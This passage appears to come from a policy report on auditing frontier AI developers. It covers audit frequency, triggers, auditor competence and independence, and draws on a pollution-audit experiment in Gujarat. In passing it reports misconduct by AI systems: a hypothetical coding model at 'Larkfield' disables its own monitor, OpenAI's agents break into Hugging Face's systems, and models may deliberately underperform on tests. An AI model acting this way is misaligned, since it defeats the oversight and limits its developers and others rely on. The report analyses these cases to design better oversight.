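| Interval | Audits a year | Average number of unexamined changes | Number just before an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Six months | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Three months | 4 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Halving the average number of unexamined changes requires twice as many audits, so each added audit achieves less. Moving from yearly to half-yearly audits lowers the average by 1.5 changes and adds one audit a year, while moving from half-yearly to quarterly audits lowers it by only 0.75 and adds two.

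The formula assumes that changes arrive evenly and matter equally, and that an audit takes no time and misses nothing. In practice, if the report appears *d* years after the auditor stops collecting evidence, readers are on average *r*(*T*/2 + *d*) changes behind. With a delay of two months, the average is 4 changes for yearly audits and 1.75 for quarterly ones. Four times as many audits cut that average by 56 percent, compared with 75 percent if reports appeared immediately. A regulator that pays for more frequent audits should therefore also set a deadline for the reports.

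### One developer's releases in 2026

Suppose an auditor had finished collecting evidence at Anthropic on January 31, 2026, and had then returned every three months. The table lists later releases whose month is known and the first audit that would have included each one.

| Release | Date in 2026 | First quarterly audit to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5 | End of April |
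| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 17 | End of April |
| Claude Mythos Preview, to selected companies | April 7 | End of April |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16 | End of April |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28 | End of July |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | End of July |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 30 | End of July |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September | End of October |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | End of January 2027 |

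All nine releases came after the January audit, the first only five days later. The last date comes from Anthropic's *Announcements* page. Goel reported in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that three more models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, were available by November 10. These also came out after the audit, because their predecessors were still current after January. A yearly audit would therefore not have covered at least 12 releases.

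According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Counting each Fable and Mythos pair as two releases rather than one would raise the total to at least 15.

Some releases are not material changes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that this model was much worse at cybersecurity tasks than the company's existing Opus models, so it probably added little cybersecurity risk. But according to Goel's article, the company claims that Mythos 5.2 can find more software vulnerabilities than earlier models. If half of the 12 releases were material, the assumption of six changes a year would be about right.

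The assumption of a steady rate fits less well. Seven of the nine releases in the table came out by the end of June. If there were no others, the average number of unexamined releases over the 12 months after the audit would be about 6, whereas the formula gives 4.5. Release dates also show only when customers received a model, which may be well after staff began using it.

### Triggers a developer cannot avoid

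A developer can easily avoid an audit trigger that depends on its own judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer that promised to reassess updated models if they had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." It argues that the frequency of testing should not depend on noticing a jump in capability, because by the time the developer notices one, it may be too large for the safeguards.

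The definitions in the last column below are suggestions. They rely on measurements, running totals or reports from other people, so that the developer doesn't decide alone whether an audit is due.

| Trigger | Definition that is easy to avoid | Definition that is harder to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| New capability threshold | The developer concludes that a model has crossed the threshold | A model reaches a warning score, set below the threshold, on tests that the auditor holds and runs on fixed dates; a missed test also counts |
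| Serious incident | The developer judges an incident to be serious | Any event on a published list, such as a disabled monitor or unauthorised access to weights, whoever reports it |
| Large training run | A single run exceeds a limit | The developer's total training compute since the last audit exceeds a limit, including fine-tuning and failed runs, checked against data-centre records |
| Change in safeguards | The developer announces a major weakening | A listed safeguard is removed, loosened or switched off beyond a set time, as shown by automatic records sent to the auditor |
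| Change of control | Someone buys the company | Anyone gains the power to appoint most of the board or overrule its safety committee, by any route; buyer and seller must both report it |

The limit on training compute applies to the total because a developer could split one large run into several smaller ones. Safeguards need their own trigger because a company can change them without training a new model. The last trigger should refer to control because a share sale, such as the planned public offering for which Anthropic began meeting investors in November 2026, can change who owns a company without changing who runs it.

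Charnock and colleagues would add increases in the computing power a model uses to answer questions and in its access to tools. Both can make an existing model more dangerous without new training.

Even a well-written trigger won't lead to an audit if nobody reports the event. The calendar audit should therefore include a search for triggering events that the developer failed to report, and finding one should lead to another audit. Larkfield's coding model first disabled its monitor in March, which would have triggered an audit under the definition in the table, regardless of how the engineers described the event in the log.

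A narrow audit after an incident should not postpone the next full one. Otherwise, a developer could use a quick check of one safeguard to delay a review of everything else. To avoid an audit every few weeks, the auditor could use one audit to cover events that occur close together, or spend a few days deciding whether an event needs a full investigation.

### The case against frequent audits

Frequent audits are expensive. If an AAL-2 audit costs roughly $1 million or more, four a year would cost at least roughly $4 million. That is about 0.8 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, and a much smaller share for the largest companies. Costs can also grow unexpectedly. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. Charnock and colleagues report that the visit lasted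 six days instead of the planned two, and that using AI to analyse the records cost about $400,000. Leading developers can afford this, and the extra days let the investigators clarify questions from earlier drafts. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting such reviews run until they meet agreed criteria, with a maximum length to limit the cost.

There are also too few auditors. Suppose ten developers each need a full audit that occupies six specialists for two months. Yearly audits would take 120 months of specialist work, or ten people working full time. Quarterly audits would take forty people. A regulator that ordered full quarterly audits before enough specialists were available would probably get worse audits, so it should require a full audit once a year and narrower ones each quarter. Setting a firm deadline for expanding the quarterly audits would give audit firms a reason to train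 staff.

Frequent, imperfect audits may be better than rare, excellent ones, although repeated audits can turn into box-ticking as auditors rush through the same checklist and staff learn the answers. Suppose *r* new problems appear each year, audits are *T* years apart, and each audit has an independent chance *p* of catching any given problem. The average number of undetected problems is *rT*(1/*p* − 1/2). With six new problems a year, a perfect yearly audit leaves an average of 3 undetected. Quarterly audits that each catch half leave 2.25, and quarterly audits do better than the perfect yearly one as long as *p* is above 40 percent. But audits are less independent if the auditor repeats the same checklist, because a problem missed in January is likely to be missed again in April. The auditor should therefore change some of the tests and samples each time.

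The objection that audits burden safety staff is harder to answer. Gomez and colleagues warn that frequent audits take people away from safety and engineering work for interviews, document requests and follow-up. After an incident, the engineer who best understands the fault may have to explain it to an auditor while trying to fix it. Automatic access to logs would reduce the number of requests, and a liaison officer could handle routine questions. An auditor could also let staff contain an urgent danger before interviewing them, provided the company preserves the evidence. Some distraction would remain, which is a good reason not to repeat the governance audit every quarter when little has changed.

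### Adjusting the interval to a developer's record

A regulator could start every developer on a yearly full audit, the frequency Illinois requires, and then change the interval according to what auditors find. Gomez and colleagues report that internal auditors already vary the interval by risk, typically reviewing high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months. A regulator could use a developer's record in a similar way, but a careful developer with a very dangerous model should still be audited frequently.

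The audit terms should include rules for changing the interval from the start, so that the regulator doesn't have to renegotiate them after a bad result. The regulator could shorten the interval to six months if a developer hides an incident, misses a deadline for repairs or gives an auditor false information. If the developer makes six material changes a year, this would reduce the average number not yet audited at any given time from 3 to 1.5. The developer could return to yearly audits after two audits in a row found the problem fixed.

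An honest incident report should not by itself shorten the regular interval between audits, although it may trigger an extra audit. If every report led to years of more frequent audits, staff would have a reason to leave incidents out of the log. At Larkfield, the regulator should penalise the failure to investigate the disabled monitor more heavily than the four log entries.

Lengthening the interval needs more caution, because a short clean record is weak evidence. Even if each yearly audit had a 63 percent chance of uncovering a serious failure, a developer with such a failure would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing three in a row. A regulator might therefore allow 18 months between governance audits after several clean results at AAL-2 or above, while keeping the quarterly security checks and the separate audits of new models. It could also withdraw the longer interval as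 soon as control of the company changed, because the clean results would be partly the work of people who no longer ran it.

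## Who is qualified to audit an AI developer?

A full audit of a frontier developer takes more kinds of skill than most organisations have, so a regulator will usually have to judge a team drawn from several organisations. It is hard to tell whether that team would notice a serious failure, because certificates and years of experience are only indirect evidence.

### Five kinds of competence

Skill at testing models is probably the scarcest qualification. A tester has to draw out everything a model can do and notice if the model is deliberately underperforming or was trained on the test questions. Brundage and colleagues point out that the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, depend on the testers' skill. A weak tester therefore tends to produce a reassuring result, which a reader of the report can't easily tell from a reliable one.

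Information security has a more established supply of auditors, because companies have long hired people to try to break into their systems. But these specialists may not look for dangers specific to AI, such as malicious examples planted in a model's training data.

An auditor also needs experts in the subject behind each danger. Judging a developer's test questions about a pathogen, for instance, takes a biologist with laboratory experience. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that some threats will need up to a dozen auditors each.

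Accounting firms are good at organisational audit, an older practice that includes choosing samples, interviewing staff who may be nervous, and tracing an incident back to the decision that allowed it.

Finally, the team has to keep secrets, since even the answer key to a biology test can be dangerous. Some material may require security clearances, and export controls can bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information, which matters because the field recruits worldwide.

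Few bodies combine all of this, partly because of pay. Stein and colleagues used salaries to measure how rare each industry's skills were, and reported about $182,000 a year for a deep-learning engineer and $95,000 for a financial accountant. An accounting firm that wanted to test models would have to pay those engineers nearly twice what it pays its accountants, and compete for them with the developers it audits. Specialist testers have the technical skills but less experience in assessing how a company is run. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments up to December 2025 concentrated on what models can do and paid little attention to governance or safety culture.

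### Putting a team together

Brundage and colleagues expect subcontracting to be common for some years. A large professional services firm could lead an audit and hire a model-testing laboratory, or several organisations could form a consortium. Either way, the lead auditor would take responsibility for the scope, the conclusions and the report.

Such a team can leave it unclear who is responsible for what. If Mercer, the firm that checked Larkfield's published documents, hired a laboratory to test the coding model, each might assume that the other was reading the incident log. Mercer might also endorse the laboratory's work without understanding it. Brundage and colleagues suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. The regulator should also check that the lead auditor can explain and challenge its subcontractors' findings,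 because a signature would not give Mercer the knowledge it lacks.

The Illinois competence test leaves room for such teams, because it counts experience of contracting with outside experts.

### Four points at which to judge competence

A regulator can judge competence when a person earns a credential, when an organisation applies for accreditation, when a developer proposes a team for a particular audit, or after the team has reported.

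Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate for individuals, covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity or capability testing. People without the certificate could still do limited technical work on an audit, which would let newcomers learn. An exam is a reasonable check on knowledge but a poor one on judgment, and the syllabus would quickly go out of date in this field.

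Accrediting the whole organisation saves the regulator time, as it does for American offshore platforms. But an accredited firm can win a contract on the reputation of its best people and then send others to do the audit.

Approving each team avoids that problem, because the regulator sees who will do the work and can compare their skills with the agreed scope. This takes more of the regulator's time, but it is manageable with five or ten developers.

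Only a review after the audit can examine what the auditor did. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The new body could give a second auditor the same access as the first, have it repeat the audit, and compare the conclusions. It could also fine a careless auditor or withdraw its accreditation, though by then the public may have relied on the bad report for a year.

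For frontier developers, approval of each team combined with later review seems best. Accreditation would become more useful as the number of audits grew.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires

The standard ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets out which bodies may certify an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies and processes by which the organisation develops, sells or uses AI. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42001, specifies what such a system must contain.

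Each auditor must have:

- education or training equivalent to university level;
- at least four years of full-time practical work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems;
- at least 24 hours of training that covers auditing AI management systems;
- at least ten days of auditing, or three management-system audits, in the past five years.

A team leader must also have taken part in every stage of at least three management-system audits. Until the end of 2027, experience with information security audits can replace some of the AI audit experience leaders need.

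The standard requires every member of the audit team to understand AI concepts and the client's line of business, but sensibly allows knowledge of risk management, data quality and bias to be divided among them. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed, which is the skill needed for Larkfield's incident log.

Before the audit, the certification body asks the client what confidential material it will not show. If the body can't audit the system properly without that material, the audit can't go ahead until the client arranges access.

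For frontier risks, however, the competence requirements leave a lot out. They don't require anyone who can test a model for dangerous abilities, judge a claim about biological weapons, or tell whether a model is hiding what it can do. They require knowledge of information security only where it applies, and don't mention the theft of model weights. A team could meet every requirement and still miss the danger that led Illinois to require audits. The standard also has to work for a shop that uses AI to detect fraud, so these gaps are hardly a fault. But a regulator would be making a serious mistake if it treated certification under the standard as proof of competence to audit a frontier developer.

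Two other rules are poorly suited to audits of frontier AI developers. The standard forbids certification bodies to outsource certification work, though they may use individual outside auditors and experts. Mercer could therefore bring in a biologist for an ISO certification but could not give part of the work to a laboratory, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for frontier audits. A certification body must also have insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover, which could be expensive for a small non-profit whose client earns billions.

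### Nine industries compared

Stein and colleagues studied nine existing audit regimes, eight American and one European, to work out whether public or private bodies should audit advanced AI. They scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven factors: the possible harm to outsiders, how uncertain the risks are, how hard it is to verify a company's claims, how sensitive the information is, how rare the skills are, how concentrated the market is, and how much public attention the risks get. They then compared the scores with the role public bodies play in three steps: developing the audit, collecting evidence and judging it.

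| Regime | Average score | Steps in which a public body takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.7 | All three |
| Aircraft safety | 2.4 | All three |
| Medical software | 2.3 | All three |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.0 | All three |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.9 | Two of the three |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | 1.9 | Developing standards |
| Financial securities | 1.5 | Developing standards |
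| Company accounts | 1.4 | Developing standards |
| Radio devices | 1.4 | Developing standards |

From this pattern, they derived three steps for deciding who should audit.

1. **Criticality.** Policymakers ask how severe and uncertain the risks are, how sensitive the information is, and how costly it is to check a company's claims. If the answers are high, the auditor must be independent of the company, which means a public body or a specialist that a public body appoints. An auditor chosen by the company is acceptable only if people understand the risks well and the tests are standardised.
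2. **Efficiency.** They ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them. A large number of audits favours private firms, provided the work doesn't expose sensitive information.
3. **Suitable auditors.** They match the auditor to the answers.

For advanced AI, public bodies should be directly involved in testing for critical risks when the tests need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms can audit governance and most security controls and run standard benchmarks, with a public body accrediting them and punishing poor work. Stein and colleagues also observe that public auditors in aviation and medicine first learned from long access to companies, then wrote clearer standards, and eventually let private auditors do more. The case for public auditors may therefore weaken as methods mature.

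The comparison is useful but can't settle the question. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that it records who audits each industry, not whether the audits work. Aviation counts as a regime with heavy public involvement, for example, but that did not prevent the Boeing 737 MAX disasters. Some of the scores are also crude. The score for public attention is based on the number of Google News results, and the score for a risk's uncertainty is based partly on the length of the relevant ISO standards. The score for advanced AI ranged from 1.7 to 2.9, so it could be lower than the power grid's or higher than that of nuclear plants. The argument for public testers depends mainly on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, which can't be established by comparing AI with nine other industries.

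Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States might need hundreds of audit staff. They took the ratio of officials to revenue in other industries and applied it to the $25 billion that generative AI earned there in 2024. The ratio for aviation implied 600 to 900 people, and the one for medical devices 100 to 200. Nuclear cybersecurity implied 1,250 to 2,000, but that figure is extrapolated from about 40 officials in a market worth well under $1 billion, so a small error in the size of the market would change it by hundreds. The estimates also rise with AI revenue, even if the number of developers stays the same. "Hundreds" is a fair guess for a body that runs the most demanding tests itself, but probably too many for one that only supervises private auditors.

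### What has changed since 2024

In Illinois, private firms will do the audits, but the state won't accredit those firms or punish them for poor work. California will vet auditors through its designation scheme, but developers don't have to use them.

The British and American government institutes have gained experience in the tests that Stein and colleagues wanted public bodies to run. Brundage and colleagues report that a small but growing number of developers have given government testers more access than ordinary users get, including to internal documents and to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This makes the institutes credible testers, but they are not yet auditors of whole companies.

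In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require evaluation by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release, alongside yearly audits by private firms. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary published by the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time. Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

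Khan also questions whether the private half is worth building, because with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. The government already has classified intelligence, secure computers and weapons experts, but it lacks access to the models, current testing methods and people with the developers' skills. Its agencies also have no practical way to share classified knowledge with testers.

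Governments may struggle to hire qualified testers, but there are so few developers that a small, skilled team would be enough. The best arrangement still seems to be for government testers to examine the few most dangerous abilities and for private auditors to cover the rest.

### Could auditors meet the demand in 2028?

Several kinds of organisation already do parts of an audit. METR and Apollo Research test models, security firms test computer systems by attacking them, and accounting and certification firms examine management controls. But Khan concludes that there is not yet a certified group of assessors for frontier AI.

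In early 2024, Stein and colleagues asked 11 specialists how many people it would take to audit one advanced model if the risks were high. Their answers allow a rough estimate of the demand for auditors.

| Work | Staff time for one developer with one model | Full-time staff for ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and cybersecurity | About 5 to 18 person-months | About 4 to 15 |
| Four demanding kinds of model test | 40 to 400 person-months | About 33 to 333 |

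The four kinds of test are attacks by subject experts, searches for dangerous abilities and tendencies using special software, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its wider effects on society. The totals exaggerate the range because they add together the low ends of separate estimates, and likewise the high ends. The estimate in the first row is probably too low for a company with many internal models.

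Even so, the gap between the rows is large enough to matter, because the Illinois audit consists mostly of the work in the first row. A few dozen competent people could do that work for every developer the law is likely to cover, especially as the audits don't all have to take place in the same month. Existing firms could probably supply these people by 2028 if each team included someone who understood model testing. The firms probably could not repeat all the demanding tests on every new model, but the law does not require this.

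Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students and other academics as auditors, since many already have the technical skills. They also worry that small auditors will turn down the riskiest developers for fear of being sued over an honest report. They would protect auditors who follow good practice, but warn against leaving nobody liable when an audit misses something.

### Strict or loose entry

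Strict rules on who can audit may leave some developers without an auditor, while loose rules let in firms that will issue clean reports because they can't detect a failure. Suppose ten developers each have one serious failure. If strict rules leave enough auditors for six developers, and those auditors catch 80 percent of failures, they will find about five of the ten. If loose rules provide an auditor for all ten, but these auditors catch only 40 percent, they will find about four.

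| Entry rules | Developers audited | Failures found, on average | False clean reports, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Loose | 10 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Under these assumptions, auditors working under the loose rules find slightly fewer failures and issue five times as many false clean reports. If the weaker auditors caught more than 48 percent of failures, auditors would find more failures under the loose rules, but their reports would still mislead the public more often, because a developer without an audit can't advertise a clean one.

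Strict rules about who can audit may leave only two or three qualified firms. Those firms can then charge what they like, and one mistaken method may affect the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied group of auditors for this reason.

A regulator could set strict qualifications for the lead auditor and anyone who assesses dangerous AI capabilities, and looser ones for supporting staff. It could also provisionally approve new firms for narrow work, then widen the approval after reviewing their first audits. If no qualified auditor were available for part of the scope, a public institute could do that part, which would be better than lowering the standard or cancelling the audit.

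### Criteria for one proposed audit

Suppose Larkfield proposes Mercer as lead auditor for a whole-company audit at AAL-2, with a model-testing laboratory and a security firm as subcontractors. The criteria below are invented, though some are based on ISO/IEC 42006 and on work by Brundage and colleagues. The regulator would check the team's independence separately.

| Criterion | Evidence the regulator requires | Mercer's proposal |
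|---|---|---|
| Every part of the scope has a competent, named person | A list that matches people to the agreed scope | Nobody can judge the biology tests |
| Model testing | Two tests of frontier models in the past two years, with more access than an ordinary user has | The laboratory qualifies |
| Information security | Recent work on protecting model weights or similar secrets | The security firm qualifies |
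| Organisational audit | A leader who has worked on every stage of three audits | Mercer qualifies easily |
| Secrets | Background checks, secure devices, and permission to see controlled information | Two testers are still waiting for clearance |
| Time | Hours promised by each person, and their other commitments | Enough |
| Responsibility | The lead auditor sees all the subcontractors' findings, can explain them, and signs the report | Mercer's partner can't explain the laboratory's method |
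| Past work | Earlier reports, known mistakes, and consent to a repeat audit | Mercer missed Larkfield's monitor failures, though they were outside its scope |
| Detecting failure | The team finds at least seven of ten failures planted in a disguised set of old records | It finds five, and marks two disabled monitors as routine faults |

The last criterion is the most useful because it directly measures an ability for which the others give only indirect evidence. If the planted failures are independent of one another, a team that catches 80 percent of such failures on average will pass about 88 percent of the time, and one that catches 40 percent will pass about 5 percent. The regulator would need new records for each test, since auditors would soon learn the old ones.

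Mercer's team has most of the skills, but the person in charge doesn't understand the most important evidence. The regulator should refuse the proposal as it stands. Larkfield could propose a new team with Oduya as lead auditor, a biologist, and Mercer as the subcontractor for governance. That team would retake the planted-failure test.

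## How can an auditor be kept independent?

A team skilled enough to find Larkfield's disabled monitor might still play down the finding to keep a client. The best protection is probably to stop the developer from choosing and paying its auditor, and to have someone else repeat part of the auditor's work without warning. An experiment with pollution auditors in India supports this combination. Rules against conflicts of interest are also useful, but many of the Indian auditors were still reporting false readings after more than a decade under several safeguards.

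### How a developer can influence its auditor

A developer that selects its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Auditors know that a reputation for leniency helps them win work, so they have a reason to be lenient even if no developer asks for a false report.

Payment adds to the pressure on an auditor even when the fee doesn't depend on the result, because the auditor also wants next year's fee. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of two credit rating agencies that graded the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

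In AI, a developer's control over access to its models may threaten an auditor's independence more than money does. An accountant who loses a client can find another, but only a handful of companies have frontier models. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may avoid findings or disclosures that could lead a developer to deny them access to its next model. Non-profit assessors that charge nothing face the same pressure.

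A developer can also offer the audit firm consulting work worth more than the audit, or jobs for the firm's staff. Some auditors may own shares in the developer. If the developer reviews the report before publication, it can ask the auditor to soften the wording, change the order, or remove a paragraph as confidential. Each change may be defensible, but readers can't judge that because they never see the draft.

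An auditor can lose impartiality without being dishonest. Psychologists whom Duflo and colleagues cite argue that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

| Source of influence | Remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses the auditor | A regulator assigns one, at random if several qualify | There may be only two or three to choose from |
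| The developer pays | Developers pay into a common fund, which pays auditors a fixed fee | If the fee is too low, auditors cut corners |
| The developer controls access | The law guarantees access, and the auditor reports any refusal | The auditor can't ask for records it doesn't know about |
| The developer offers other work | A ban on consulting for the client before and after the audit | Some capable firms will prefer the consulting |
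| The developer offers jobs or shares | Waiting periods, and no shares for the lead auditor | Many specialists have worked for a developer |
| Long relationships make auditors too trusting | Rotation to a new auditor after some years | The new auditor has to learn the company's systems |
| The developer edits the report | The auditor sends the draft to the regulator and the developer together | Someone still has to remove real secrets |
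| Nobody notices careless or false work | Repeat checks, and liability for negligence | Repeat checks expose secrets to more people, and fear of lawsuits may deter small firms |

Regulators often choose milder remedies. In 2002, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation of company auditors, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, its main response to the accounting scandals of the time. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform enacted in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

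### Recommendations for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a developer they audit, and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They don't propose a complete ban because many experts in frontier AI hold such shares, and former employees of a private company can't easily sell them at short notice. They leave harder cases, such as owning shares through an index fund, to more detailed standards.

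Brundage and colleagues also want to limit how much of an audit firm's income comes from one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10 or 15 percent of annual fees. At 15 percent, a firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size, which might be nearly the whole industry. They therefore accept that AI may need a higher limit. A firm could also stay below the limit by working for other kinds of companies.

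Waiting periods would apply to people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction. If a long wait would exclude too many specialists, someone who recently worked for the developer could do a narrow technical job as a subcontractor but could not lead the audit. This is a sensible compromise, provided the auditor names the person and the job in the audit report. Public registers would list auditors' financial ties and affiliations.

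Brundage and colleagues also want standard contracts, so that a developer can't shop around for an auditor that accepts weak terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, which testing organisations set up in December 2025, has issued its first standard, AEF-1. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

Once the auditor has a draft, the company could correct factual errors, add missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions at fixed points. The auditor would keep a record of the company's responses. If they still disagreed, they could go to arbitration without delaying the audit.

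Brundage and colleagues agreed that an auditor's fee should never depend on its findings, but they considered this rule insufficient. Illinois and California have adopted the rule but still leave the developer to pay. Brundage and colleagues listed several sources of money other than the developer, including insurers, a regulator-run fund, an industry levy, and business customers in high-risk fields. Insurers are attractive because they lose money when they underestimate a risk, though they have little reason to pay for close scrutiny of harms their policies exclude. Brundage and colleagues recommended no particular model because there was so little evidence, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026.

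### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on paying auditors differently comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. The auditors in the experiment were private firms that the plants hired and paid. An audit team visits each plant in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state pollution regulator.

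Under the scheme's safeguards, the regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the system produced unreliable information. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so at least some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

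Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that began in 2009. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A random draw placed 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
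- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, at the same places and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

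Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants audited under the old rules. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. Seventy-three percent of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges'. An auditor who invents a reading has reason to choose one just below the limit, because it shows compliance without looking suspiciously good.

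Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit under the old rules and about 5 percent under the new ones. Some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, 39 percent of auditors' readings under the new rules still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the scheme. The result also suggests that incentives can change how auditors report, whatever bias they feel towards a client.

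### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how spread out readings are around their average.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The difference in air pollution was smaller and could have been due to chance.

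The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to gain from cleaning up. The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reason to think the readings were genuine.

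Truthful reports could affect pollution because the regulator was willing to act. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. A truthful audit might change much less at an AI developer whose worst likely penalty is a $1 million fine.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all four. The results could have looked the same if only the repeat checks had an effect. Testing every combination of the changes would have needed 16 groups, with only about 30 plants in each.

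Duflo and colleagues also expected the changes to depend on each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Repeat checks would be weak if plants could still choose an auditor known for leniency. Even a randomly assigned auditor can't do honest work if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the readings.

Two findings hint at the effects of separate parts of the new rules. When auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise when the bonuses began, so something else may have changed at the same time. There was also tentative evidence that audit firms became more accurate at plants under the old rules after the colleges had recently checked the firms' work.

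The Gujarat experiment doesn't prove that the cheapest part of the package would work on its own. It also gives little support to rotation by itself, since Gujarat already had a three-year limit when auditors were inventing readings.

### From factories to AI developers

The conflict of interest is much the same in AI, but Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, while AI may have only two or three that can lead a full audit. Choosing at random among three firms would still remove the reward for leniency, because a lenient report would not help a firm win the next contract. Random choice can't work if only one firm is qualified, but otherwise the regulator could assign the lead auditor at random and let it choose its specialist subcontractors, subject to the usual checks on their competence and independence.

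Measurement is a harder problem. An engineering college can check an auditor's reading by sampling the same outlet with the same equipment. But two good testers may disagree about how much a model could help someone make a pathogen, because the result depends on their skill and on what they count as help. If they were paid for agreeing, they would have a reason to use the same cautious methods, and could then miss the same dangers.

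Repeat checks in AI would therefore work best on questions with a definite answer. A second firm could read the same 60 random entries in Larkfield's incident log, check whether engineers opened each alert within one working day, and confirm that the model Oduya tested was the one in use. If Oduya had misreported these facts, the regulator could cut its fee. If the two firms disagreed on a matter of judgment, the regulator could publish both opinions with secrets removed.

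Even if each yearly audit has only a 20 percent chance of being repeated by the regulator, an auditor that files false reports on one developer for five years has about a 67 percent chance of facing at least one repeat. For ten developers with audits that cost $1 million each, the audits and an average of two full repeats would cost about $12 million a year. Equal shares would be $1.2 million per developer, though the largest should probably pay more.

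The 80 percent fall in false reports in Gujarat can't be used to predict the effect on AI audits. Many of the auditors there appear to have invented numbers, which left a lot of room for improvement. An AI auditor is more likely to accept a narrow question or soften a conclusion, and taking a second set of readings would not reveal either. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

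### Audits of large online platforms in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act has led to many audits of technology companies, but it leaves each company to hire and pay its own auditor. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year.

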